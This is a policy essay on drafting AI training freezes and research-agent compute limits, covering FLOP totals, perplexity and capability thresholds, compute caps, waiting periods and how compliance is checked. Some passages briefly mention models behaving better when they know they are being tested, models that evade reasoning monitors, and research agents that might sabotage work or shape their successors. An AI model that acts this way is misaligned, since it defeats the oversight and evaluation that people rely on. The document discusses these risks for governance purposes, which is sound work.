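A running total makes continued pretraining easy to handle. If a developer takes a model trained with 8×10^23 FLOP and trains it for another 4×10^23, the total is 1.2×10^24, which the law forbids even though each stage was under the limit. The total should also include reinforcement learning. The LessWrong post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that reinforcement learning compute had almost caught up with pretraining compute for xAI's Grok 4, and possibly for GPT-5. If that is typical, a law that counts only pretraining misses nearly half of the total. The count should include the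 compute the model uses to attempt practice problems, because otherwise a developer could classify much of its reinforcement learning as ordinary use.

Distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one (the teacher), is more awkward to handle. Adding all of the teacher's compute to the student's total would forbid nearly every cheap small model on the market, but counting only the student's own training would ignore where its ability came from. A reasonable compromise is to also count the inference compute used to generate the outputs the student trains on, since a student is normally weaker than its teacher and so is not a successor.

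The exception is a teacher model that uses much more compute than usual. A developer can have its best model attempt each problem many times at length, keep the successful attempts, and train a new model on them. The new model may then solve in one attempt problems that took the old one many, and the developer can repeat the procedure. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, the 100-billion-parameter model would reach 10^24 FLOP after 50 million attempts, not counting training on the results. The running total would therefore show a large effort of this kind but not a small, well-chosen one.

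Developers can also split a run into parallel branches. Suppose a developer starts from a base model trained with 5×10^23 FLOP, trains five copies separately on different subjects with 2×10^23 FLOP each, and then merges them into one model. Each copy's total is 7×10^23 FLOP. The merged model's total should be 1.5×10^24 FLOP, counting the shared base once and adding all five branches. The same rule has to apply when the branches belong to different companies.

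Today's best models are already above 10^24, so a ban based on a running total would, if read strictly, forbid even a small update that fixes a security flaw. A reporting law does not have this problem. The ban therefore needs an allowance for further training of existing models, counted from the day the freeze begins. The allowance should be small, because developers have obtained very large gains from post-training alone. A developer that uses it should have to show that the updated model does not score higher than before on an agreed set of capability tests. The law also needs a provision for runs already under way, because a ban on starting runs would let them finish, which could give each developer one more generation of models.

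### A line in test scores

A freeze could be defined by what models can do, since that is the concern. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei has called for rules that block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. A capability threshold does not become more permissive as training methods improve, and it covers post-training as well as pretraining.

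Anthropic's index, AECI, illustrates how a freeze based on a score limit would work. Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, scores 179.4. Two unreleased models, from September and November, score 181.8 and 186.3. A limit of 180 would have allowed every model Anthropic has released but blocked those two.

A developer gets the score only after it has trained the model. The law can then restrict what the developer does with the model, but someone could still steal the weights. To stop a run in progress, a regulator would have to rely on forecasts or require the developer to save copies of the model during pretraining and test each one after a short round of post-training. Neither method is exact, so the limit would need a margin for error.

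Scores also depend on test conditions. A model may pass a threshold with many attempts, good tools and hours to think, but miss it with five attempts and no tools. In its published comparison with OpenAI, Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal set-up but OpenAI's models in the set-up available to the public. A statute would have to specify the tools, the number of attempts and the token budget, and update them as practice changes.

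Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure. A benchmark that every model nearly completes can no longer show which models have crossed the freeze's capability threshold. A developer under a freeze would also have a reason to want low scores. Kaplan thinks this is less of a danger for a broad capability index than for other measures, because a company that really lowers its scores has a worse product to sell, and auditors can catch a company that lies about lowering them. That argument is weaker for models that a company uses only for its own research.

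### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and base shared safety standards on it (Pachocki, 2026).

After pretraining, the developer gives the model text that it has never seen. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the developer records the probability *p* that it gave to the token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

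log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0. Pretraining lowers this number, so researchers also call it the pretraining loss.

OpenAI published the figure for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on part of its codebase that it had kept out of training. The table lists some of these figures alongside Anthropic's AECI scores, where known. The figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from Aubard (2026), *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, and the rest come from 机器之心.

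| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | |

If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 37%, and the November model 48%. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68, where the mean probability is roughly 50%, but does not know what they will be. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on this scale.

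The proposal is a set of "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The post does not say where the first limit should be or who would judge whether a company had kept to it.

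A freeze that limits perplexity has an advantage over one that limits FLOP. Perplexity is calculated from the model's loss, which reflects both the compute and the methods used in pretraining, so better pretraining methods do not make the limit less strict. Developers also monitor the loss throughout a run and can stop when it reaches the limit, before reinforcement learning begins.

### How fast the loss is falling

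METR's analysis of the series suggests that a limit near 0.70 would take effect soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the newer rate continued from the November model's loss of 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the old rate, it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70.

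On LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for a less dramatic explanation: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then used two years of accumulated research all at once. The table fits that explanation quite well, since the loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and o3. Mowshowitz reads the data similarly, attributing nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small.

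On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The loss fell from 0.313 to 0.279 between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and from 0.250 to 0.225 between Mythos Preview in April 2026 and the unreleased model of November. The later annual rate is more than twice the earlier one, though comparing an unreleased model with released ones exaggerates the change somewhat. A backlog at OpenAI cannot explain a steeper curve at Anthropic. But the change at Anthropic is much smaller than OpenAI's sevenfold jump, so gw is probably right about a good part of that jump, and a drafter should not assume that the rate of 0.156 will last.

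METR also found that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index had not sped up as much as the decline in loss, so a given drop in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain on the index.

### Objections and replies

Anthropic's losses lie between 0.2 and 0.35 and OpenAI's between 0.7 and 1. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the companies tested on different text and use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. A single limit on the raw loss would therefore stop Anthropic's models first.

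OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard, and they are right. Suppose two models are tested on the same 1,000 characters. The first splits them into 250 tokens and has an average loss of 0.8 per token, while the second splits them into 400 tokens and has an average loss of 0.5. Both have a total loss of 200, or 0.2 per character, so they predict the text equally well. A law should state the limit per character or per byte, measured on a fixed body of text that a third party keeps secret from every developer.

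Gaming is a more serious problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so its perplexity is infinite even though it could be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but Kaplan lists subtler ones, according to 机器之心. A developer could change how the learning rate (the size of the training steps) declines at the end of pretraining, add other objectives to next-token prediction, or format its training data differently from the test data. Each can make the loss look worse without harming the post-trained model, and the developer loses nothing because customers do not pay for a low loss.

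Larsen and colleagues answer that competent auditors could read the training code and data, and could briefly train the model further to reveal any ability its developer had hidden. They think such auditors would catch the worst cases and could then improve the standard. They concede that in other cases it may be unclear what counts as gaming, for instance when a company changes its training objective for good technical reasons. Davidmanheim considers perplexity harder to game than most alternatives, but agrees that a developer that wanted to sabotage it for a known dataset could easily do so. Auditors with full access would probably be enough for a freeze of a few months among companies that want it to work. If a company doesn't want it to work, perplexity is a weaker measure than FLOP, because a developer can understate FLOP only by hiding chips or misreporting their use.

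Perplexity also has a mathematical limitation as a measure. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate of two, because perplexity also depends on how confident a model is. This probably matters little for models that differ as much as successive generations do.

For a freeze, the most important objection to perplexity is that it doesn't capture gains from post-training. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their AECI scores rise from 127 to 149. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5, which scores 137, and allowed o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but their scores rise from 130 to 140.5.

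Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would get past such a limit, using 19 reasoning models with public weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss in a way that does not depend on the tokenizer, then fitted a linear function that predicts the capability score from the loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). The kind of text used for the test made little difference, which somewhat weakens the complaint that OpenAI measured only code.

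A perplexity limit could at most halve the pace of progress if the result applies to the leading companies, but Ivanov is unsure that it does. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies under a real limit would put far more effort into post-training than they did in the period the data cover. The slowdown could also be larger if post-training runs out of easy gains without better base models. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely build smarter systems despite the limit. They still support the proposal as a first standard that others could extend.

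Kaplan argues instead that a limit on pretraining alone could make models less safe. Companies would apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller base models, so any flaw in the thousands of training environments would have more influence on how the model behaves. Kaplan's evidence comes from four Claude models that went through the same post-training. In automated audits, the misalignment score (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly admits, because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. OpenAI also found that stronger base models can do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. But whatever the audits show, companies would still have the incentive Kaplan describes, which is a good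 reason for any freeze on pretraining to cover reinforcement learning too.

Kaplan would keep the loss as an early warning and add capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how far AI is speeding up AI research. A freeze could combine measures in a similar way. A limit on the running total of FLOP sets in advance which runs may start. A loss limit catches runs that stay under the FLOP limit by using better methods, and capability tests catch gains from post-training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, wants at least as much attention given to how much of the development work AI does, which neither the two limits nor the capability tests measure.

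### Anthropic's six weeks

The nearest thing to a training freeze so far has been voluntary. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and its models' alignment, meaning how reliably they behave as people intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision. He calls the delay very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

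It needed none of the definitions above, because Anthropic knew which run it meant and did not have to specify a FLOP count, a score or a loss. Anthropic also chose the safety standard that the next generation must meet, and will judge for itself whether that generation meets it. A law cannot work like that, because it has to bind companies that would rather not stop and would describe their next run as something else.

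The delay applies only to one model's pretraining and leaves the rest of Anthropic's research and development running, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). Customers keep the current models, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). The announcement does not stop the company from post-training its existing base models, running experiments for the next one or using research agents, all of which could keep its chips in use.

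Two other measures affect more of the research process. Rojas reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to work such as alignment, which takes people away from capabilities research. Anthropic is also introducing a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

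Neither measure removes the models Anthropic already had. By 4 December, Anthropic was using its unreleased November model internally. That model had the lowest loss on Kaplan's chart and an AECI score almost seven points above Fable 5.2's.

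## Writing a limit on compute for research agents

Anthropic's six-week delay left its research agents running, as any rule that covers only training would. A limit on the agents is harder to draft than a training threshold. An inspector can recognise a large training run by its size, but an agent that rewrites a data filter may use the same chips, and even the same model, as one that answers a customer's question. The drafter has to define which work counts as AI research and how to total the compute it uses.

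### How much of the research loop to cover

A cap can be narrow, covering only the inference compute of research agents, or broad, covering all compute for capabilities R&D, including experiments and training. Dean and Larsen use an invented company to illustrate their broad cap.

| Use of compute | Before the cap | After the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
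| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Dean and Larsen have a stricter limit in mind than the one in this illustration. They estimate that the policy would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, assuming a cap of 15% from January 2027. A company that starts at 64% would have to cut its capabilities R&D compute by more than three quarters. Dean and Larsen think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to put a more durable policy in place.

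The broad cap also restricts training. If the invented company has 100,000 chips of the 2023 type, it can put up to 64,000 of them into a training run before the cap, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 45 days. Under the cap, the same run takes 193 days on 15,000 chips and leaves none for experiments or agents. But the cap doesn't forbid any particular run, so the company can still train a successor if it gives up other research to do so. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take only 19 days on the 15,000 chips, and many of this year's Claude models took far less than 10^26.

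A narrow cap affects far fewer chips than the broad cap. If agents take 12% of R&D compute, as Anthropic estimated for one week in July, the invented company's agents use about 8,000 chips. Halving that would free 4,000 chips, compared with 49,000 under the broad cap.

A legislature may find the narrow cap easier to accept because it targets automation and does not limit human researchers' experiments. It is also easier to get around. A developer could replace some agents with ordinary search programs that try thousands of settings without a language model choosing them, and these trials would count as experiments, which the narrow cap does not cover. The law would also have to say whether a human researcher who asks a model for help is using a research agent. The simplest answer is to count all inference that the research staff or their programs request, including chat. A broad cap avoids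 both problems because it covers agents, chat and experiments.

### Tokens, chip-hours and H100-equivalents

Tokens are easy to count, since developers already meter them to bill customers. But a token from a model with 100 billion active parameters takes about ten times as much computation as one from a model with 10 billion. So a cap on tokens would encourage a developer to run its research on its largest and most capable model, which is the opposite of what the cap is for. Companies also use different tokenizers, so the same limit would allow some more text than others.

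Chip-hours measure the hardware directly, but newer chips do more computation in an hour. Dean and Larsen therefore propose converting every chip into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, and having each company publish its conversion ratios. If a newer chip counts as 2.5 H100s, then 10,000 of them running for an hour use 25,000 H100-equivalent hours.

The right ratio depends on the job. Training speed depends mostly on how fast a chip does arithmetic, whereas the speed of generating tokens often depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory. The newer chip might equal 2.5 H100s in training and 4 in inference. If the law sets the ratio at 2.5 for every job, a developer can run its agents on these chips and get 60% more work out of them than the cap is meant to allow. A narrow cap should therefore use ratios measured on inference, while a broad cap needs a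 separate ratio for each kind of job.

### A share of the fleet or a fixed amount

Dean and Larsen state their cap as a percentage of a company's compute. A percentage suits companies of different sizes, but the amount of research it allows grows as a company adds chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that a developer's installed compute doubles every six months, about as fast as Anthropic's spending on compute grew from mid-2025 to mid-2026. At this rate, the company with 100,000 chips has 400,000 after a year, and its 15% allowance grows from 15,000 chips to 60,000. In the thirteenth month, the allowance passes the 64,000 chips that the company used before the cap.

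The same growth makes compute cuts less effective in Gan's model, an economic simulation of one developer during an AI takeoff. Halving the share of compute that goes to capability research delays the end of an 18-month takeoff by 4.1 months, compared with 7.5 months if the fleet did not grow.

A fixed amount stops this drift, but agents can still do more under it as research tasks come to need less compute. Suppose a narrow cap allows agents 4,000 H100-equivalents, or 96,000 chip-hours a day. If a typical research task takes ten chip-hours, the agents can complete 9,600 tasks a day. If smaller models and better inference code then reduce this to one chip-hour per task, they can complete 96,000 a day under the same cap. The table shows what happens if this tenfold fall takes a year and the fleet doubles every six months. Both caps start at 4,000 chips, which is 4% of the fleet.

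| Months after the cap takes effect | Tasks a day, fixed amount | Tasks a day, 4% share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,600 | 9,600 |
| 6 | 30,000 | 61,000 |
| 12 | 96,000 | 384,000 |
| 18 | 304,000 | 2.4 million |

To hold the agents to 9,600 tasks a day, the regulator would have to lower the share from 4% to 0.1% within a year. A 0.1% share is smaller than any plausible error in a company's compute accounts, so a cap on agent compute can slow the growth of research but cannot hold the amount constant for long.

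A regulator could at least measure how fast the limit is loosening. It could choose a fixed set of research tasks, have developers report every quarter how much compute their agents need to complete them, and lower the limit as that amount falls, much as governments adjust pensions for inflation. This measure would understate the loosening, because newer agents can also complete tasks that older ones could not with any amount of compute.

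For a freeze of a few months, a fixed number of H100-equivalent hours is better than a percentage of the company's compute. The limit doesn't rise as the fleet grows, and the compute needed for a given amount of agent work has less time to fall. Over several years, a fixed limit would become severe for a company whose legitimate research grows with its business, so a percentage that falls on a published schedule would work better.

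A percentage limit also has to define which chips count towards the total. If idle chips count, a company with 100,000 chips can buy 20,000 old ones, leave them switched off and raise its 15% allowance from 15,000 chips to 18,000. Dean and Larsen list idle compute as a separate category, covering spares, downtime and new racks not yet in use, so a law could easily exclude it. The problem is larger for Google, because its data centres also run search and other services. If the chips for those services count, a 15% limit might not restrict its AI research at all.

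The averaging period also matters. A company could meet an annual average of 15% by using 60% of its compute for capabilities R&D for three months and none for the other nine, and three months at 60% is enough to train a successor. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies might report every two weeks, and a cap that applied to each report would prevent this.

### The border between capabilities and safety

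Every version of the cap needs a definition of capabilities research. Dean and Larsen count all compute that advances capabilities at all, even if the same work also improves safety. They admit this is hard to define precisely, and care mainly that a company cannot use its exempt compute to greatly advance capabilities.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three tests for a definition. Restricting the work it covers should slow AI progress substantially, the restriction should still do so if companies relabel their activities, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition. A law that counted everything an AI company does as capabilities work would pass all three tests. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because it would leave compute for safety research and preserve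 outside access to models, which spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. They therefore exempt narrowly defined safety work and product development, but suggest dropping these exemptions if they prove too hard to judge.

In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. They also think it matters little how a company classifies activities that use hardly any compute. Such activities add little to the total, but all compute caps share the weakness that they can't stop them. The agents in Anthropic's April project, for example, needed so little compute that no cap of a realistic size would have stopped them.

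Evaluations are a hard case because one test can serve two purposes. A company may test whether a finished model can plan a cyberattack, which is safety work, or run a coding benchmark after every experiment to find the best training method, which is capabilities research. A cyberattack test also measures programming skill, so a company can't classify a test by its name alone. A workable rule would depend on who uses the results. It would exempt tests that a separate safety team runs on finished models and limit the compute for tests whose scores guide the next experiment.

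Reinforcement-learning rollouts are a model's attempts at practice problems during training. The broad cap counts them if they make the model more capable. A narrow cap could exempt them as training, but a developer could then do research outside the cap by using real research problems as practice. For example, the model might make a thousand attempts to speed up the company's training code, and the developer would train on the successful attempts and also put the fastest version into use. A narrow cap should therefore count any rollout on the developer's own research problems, and any rollout whose output the developer uses for something besides training that model.

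Coding help for product teams is harmless in most cases. For example, an agent that repairs a billing page doesn't help build the next model. But if an agent halves the number of chips needed to run customer service, research agents can use the same improvement and cost half as much to run. The exemption for product development should therefore cover only code that research teams don't use. If a company later copies exempt code into its research systems, it should have to retroactively count the compute used to write that code.

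Even customer traffic can contribute to capabilities, because companies train on some of it. Dean and Larsen put this contribution at 2% of compute in their example. They seem to include it in the capabilities share, since their headline figures of 66% before the cap and 20% after it are slightly above those for R&D alone. A law should include it too, or a company could collect much of its training data using compute classed as customer service.

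Lifland and colleagues propose a way to avoid many of these judgments. In one of their options, a company must spend, for example, at least 70% of its compute on inference for customers and at least 25% on "transparent" safety work. It must publish all the code and outputs from the safety work, with limited exceptions. Auditors then check only whether the company published the work, not whether it was safety research. A company has little reason to use this compute to develop an advance that it must give to its rivals. These minimums leave 5% for everything else, which is much tighter than a 15% cap.

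The weakness of this option is that any capabilities advance from the published work reaches every developer, including those in countries without a cap. Exceptions to publication also bring back some of the difficult judgments. A company should not publish a method for making a model attack hospitals, for example, so someone has to decide which findings are too dangerous to publish, and companies would have a motive to put their most valuable results in that category. A publication requirement would probably still be easier to enforce than a legal definition of safety research, because competitors would read the results closely and complain.

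### Where the freed chips go

A cap alone restricts one use of a company's chips without specifying how the company must use the rest. In Dean and Larsen's example, customers receive about 32 of the 45 percentage points that capabilities R&D loses, and the misuse classifiers and other R&D receive 7 each. This assumes that customers want two and a half times their previous share of the fleet, which may be true only if prices fall. If the extra service is profitable, the company can use the income to buy more chips, and a percentage cap would then allow it more compute for research.

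The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, would make the reallocation conditional. The government would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff to other work. This could include running models for users, building new applications, and doing research that makes further automation safer, either by improving the models or by helping society withstand their misuse.

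IFP does not set the thresholds. One candidate measure is the share of research work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. IFP argues that concrete thresholds could help people with different forecasts to agree. This is plausible, because someone who doubts that automation will speed up AI much can accept a rule that would never apply if they are right. IFP accepts that progress under its version of pacing might still be much faster than it is today.

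The government could react too late. At Anthropic, that share went from almost nothing to about a quarter in five months. If officials start designing incentives only after a company crosses the threshold, the company could be far beyond it by the time they finish. Both the thresholds and the responses would have to be law beforehand. Incentives may also be too weak to stop a company that expects to dominate the market if it keeps going. Lifland calls this conditional pacing, and it can apply to some companies but not others, or lapse from one week to the next. An unconditional cap, such as 10% of compute throughout the takeoff, is cruder but doesn't depend on anyone noticing the danger in time.

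Gan uses a model to examine who should give up compute if a regulator wants more safety research. The developer in the model starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. If the extra safety compute comes from customers, they lose services immediately, but every new capability arrives on its original date. If it comes from capability research, later capabilities are delayed, which gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each one but also keeps the developer at each dangerous level for longer. Customers also wait longer for better models and for the chips freed when capability research finishes.

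Whether it is better to take compute from customers or from research depends mainly on how many of those chips could serve customers afterwards. Gan measures the reduction in risk per unit of customer service lost. If all the chips could serve customers, the figure is 0.084 when the compute comes from customers and 0.062 when it comes from research, so taking it from customers is better. If none could, the figure for research rises to 0.111 and research becomes the better source. The two options are equal at a customer share of 63.5% after the research ends.

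The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than about 64% of compute, because cutting its share then causes less delay. Gan reports that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2026 went to uses other than paying customers. On these figures, research is the cheaper source of compute even if customers could use every chip freed by the cut.

The numbers depend on assumed risks, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and on the assumption that half of the learning from safety research needs no dedicated compute. Under that assumption, doubling the safety share of compute from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. If that is roughly right, moving chips to safety research is a poor substitute for giving it more time.

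Gan's regulator wants to reduce risk with the least loss to customers, and does not want delay for its own sake. A rule that moves compute from customers to safety research does not slow capability research. Such a rule may be good policy, but it isn't a pause, because a pause has to take compute from capability research, whoever receives it.

### Limiting which models may do research

A drafter can also limit which models do the research instead of how much compute they use. Under a capability ceiling, a developer may run any number of research agents as long as their model scores below a set level. A ceiling of 180 on Anthropic's index would allow research by Fable 5.2 but not by the unreleased models of September and November.

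The ceiling makes it illegal only to use those two models as researchers. The company may still train them and, unless the law also forbids it, sell access to them. As Lifland and colleagues point out, the ceiling delays the point at which models doing research are capable enough to sabotage the work or to shape their successors to suit themselves. A compute cap does little about this danger, because a company may put its newest and least understood model to work on the next one straight away, provided it runs few enough copies.

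A waiting period lets each new model join the research after a set time, so the ceiling rises automatically, whereas a fixed ceiling stays in place until someone raises it. elifland and romeo describe two ways to write a waiting period. The law can require the model itself to be at least that old, or only to be no more capable than the best model the developer had trained by the start of the period. The second version lets a developer train a new model that matches the older one but needs less compute to run, and use it immediately. If the new model halves the compute each agent needs, the developer can run twice as many agents. A rule based on age is stricter because it delays this gain until the wait ends, and an auditor can apply it without testing capabilities.

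Proposals differ widely on how long the wait should be. Lifland and colleagues suggested about nine months in August. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei proposes starting with 60 to 90 days and letting a qualified agency increase this substantially. Anthropic has started with 14 days as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei said this could grow over time. The most detailed design, in annawang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), starts at 10 days and could rise to 90.

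| Proposal | Length of the wait | What the new model may not do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| annawang | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | Any internal work except safety testing |
| Anthropic's trial | 14 days | Improve future models |
| Amodei | 60 to 90 days at first | Improve future frontier models |
| Lifland and colleagues | About 9 months | AI research and development |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) quote Amodei's description of the waiting period as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". They object that the research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

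How far the agents' model lags behind the newest one depends on how often the developer finishes a new model. If that happens every 60 days, a 14-day wait leaves the agents on an outdated model for 14 days out of every 60. A 60-day wait keeps them one model behind at all times, and a nine-month wait keeps them four or five behind. If progress speeds up and a new model arrives every 15 days, the same 60-day wait keeps them four models behind.

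A waiting period therefore becomes stricter as the research loop speeds up, whereas a compute cap loosens as fleets grow and tasks need less compute. But a low cap is stricter on the day the law takes effect, because it forces the developer to switch off agents immediately, while a waiting period removes only models that are too new. This is the main reason elifland and romeo would ideally combine the two, and it favours the cap for a short emergency pause.

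### The clock and its exceptions

In annawang's design, the waiting period for a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from some point in training, starts when the developer files its hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights, so the developer cannot later swap in a different model. The developer files one for each checkpoint it may want to use. Until the wait ends, it may use that checkpoint internally only for safety testing.

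The developer may keep training the checkpoint's own weights during the wait. Annawang considered also blocking the training of the next checkpoint, but decided against it because developers would test fewer checkpoints if each test halted their work, and because unused methods would build up during the delay. The exemption reopens the loophole with rollouts, since a model in training could practise on the company's real research problems. The law should forbid the developer from using the outputs of that practice elsewhere until the wait is over.

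Amodei's version bars a model only from improving future frontier models. A company could use it to write product code or answer legal questions from the first day, which makes the wait much less disruptive, but auditors would have to decide whether each internal task counts as capabilities research. Annawang's ban on all internal use except safety testing is more disruptive but far simpler to enforce. For a wait of 10 or 14 days, the simpler rule seems worth the disruption. At 90 days, companies would press hard for an exemption for ordinary work.

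Neither proposal applies to every small update. Amodei's covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", and annawang's covers a family of models once any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model that completed its wait. Suppose that "substantially" means five points on Anthropic's index and that Fable 5.2 was the last model to complete a wait. The September model is 2.4 points above Fable 5.2, so it would be exempt under annawang's rule. The November model is only 4.5 points above the September one but 6.9 above Fable 5.2, so the rule would cover it. If the law instead compared each model with its immediate predecessor, both would be exempt, and a developer could keep increasing capabilities in small steps.

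A developer may claim in good faith that a model is not covered and later find out that it is. Annawang would penalize the developer in that case, and would exempt all models below a certain absolute level of capability. Under an emergency exception, if a harmful model is already causing damage and the developer has just trained one that could counter it, the auditor can release that one checkpoint early for that purpose only. A public body then confirms or revokes the decision.

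A fixed number of days is easier to enforce than a requirement to test until the model is safe, but the right number will change. Annawang expects more capable models to have problems that short tests miss, such as those that appear only when many copies work together, a task runs for a long time, or a model keeps memories between tasks. An agent that goes wrong only in the third week of a project will pass every test in a 14-day wait. This is a good reason to let an agency lengthen the period, as Amodei proposes.

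Finally, the drafter must decide whether the wait also applies to customers. Under an internal-only rule, a company may sell a new model on the day it finishes it, but may not use the model for its own research. Its rivals can then use that model for their research, unless the law stops them, and the company can use their models in return. A uniform rule prevents this by delaying the public release too, but it makes customers wait. Lifland also warns that a company could run the barred research through its own public service and bring the results back in. A ban on using any model for frontier AI research during its waiting period, whoever owns it and wherever it runs, would cover all of these cases without delaying the release to other customers, though auditors would also have to monitor customer traffic.

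## Checking that each freeze is kept

A limit on training runs or research agents works only if someone outside the company can tell how it uses its chips. Anthropic has called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes a developer's total compute, and how it is split between training and inference, among the things inspectors can check now or soon. Checking a training freeze mostly requires knowing that split, but checking a cap on agent compute also requires separating the inference used by research agents from the inference used by customers.

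### The marks of a training run

A large pretraining run is hard to hide from someone inside the data centre. The developer splits thousands of chips into groups, each of which holds a copy of the model and processes different text. After every step, the groups must combine their changes to the weights into one update. If the model has 100 billion weights at two bytes each, every copy has about 200 gigabytes of changes to share per step. The chips therefore need very fast links and usually sit close together. They draw a lot of power day and night, whereas the power used to serve customers rises and falls with demand. The run also produces a new set of weights.

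Inference leaves few of these signs. The weights stay the same during inference, so copies of a model don't need to synchronize with each other and can run in separate buildings. They mostly send out text, and a million tokens take up only a few megabytes.

An inspector can estimate the size of a run from the number of chips and how many days they run. Suppose 1,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second in theory, work on one run for 29 days. If the inspector knows only that between 30% and 50% of this capacity does useful work, the total is between 7.5×10^23 and 1.25×10^24 FLOP. The developer's training logs would narrow the range. An error of 25% either way seems tolerable, given that GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3.

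A developer close to the threshold would still dispute the count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for deciding which activities to count or how to report them. Its first principle is to count all the compute a project uses, though it accepts practical approximations. A freeze that relies on a running total for each set of weights would need a similar standard.

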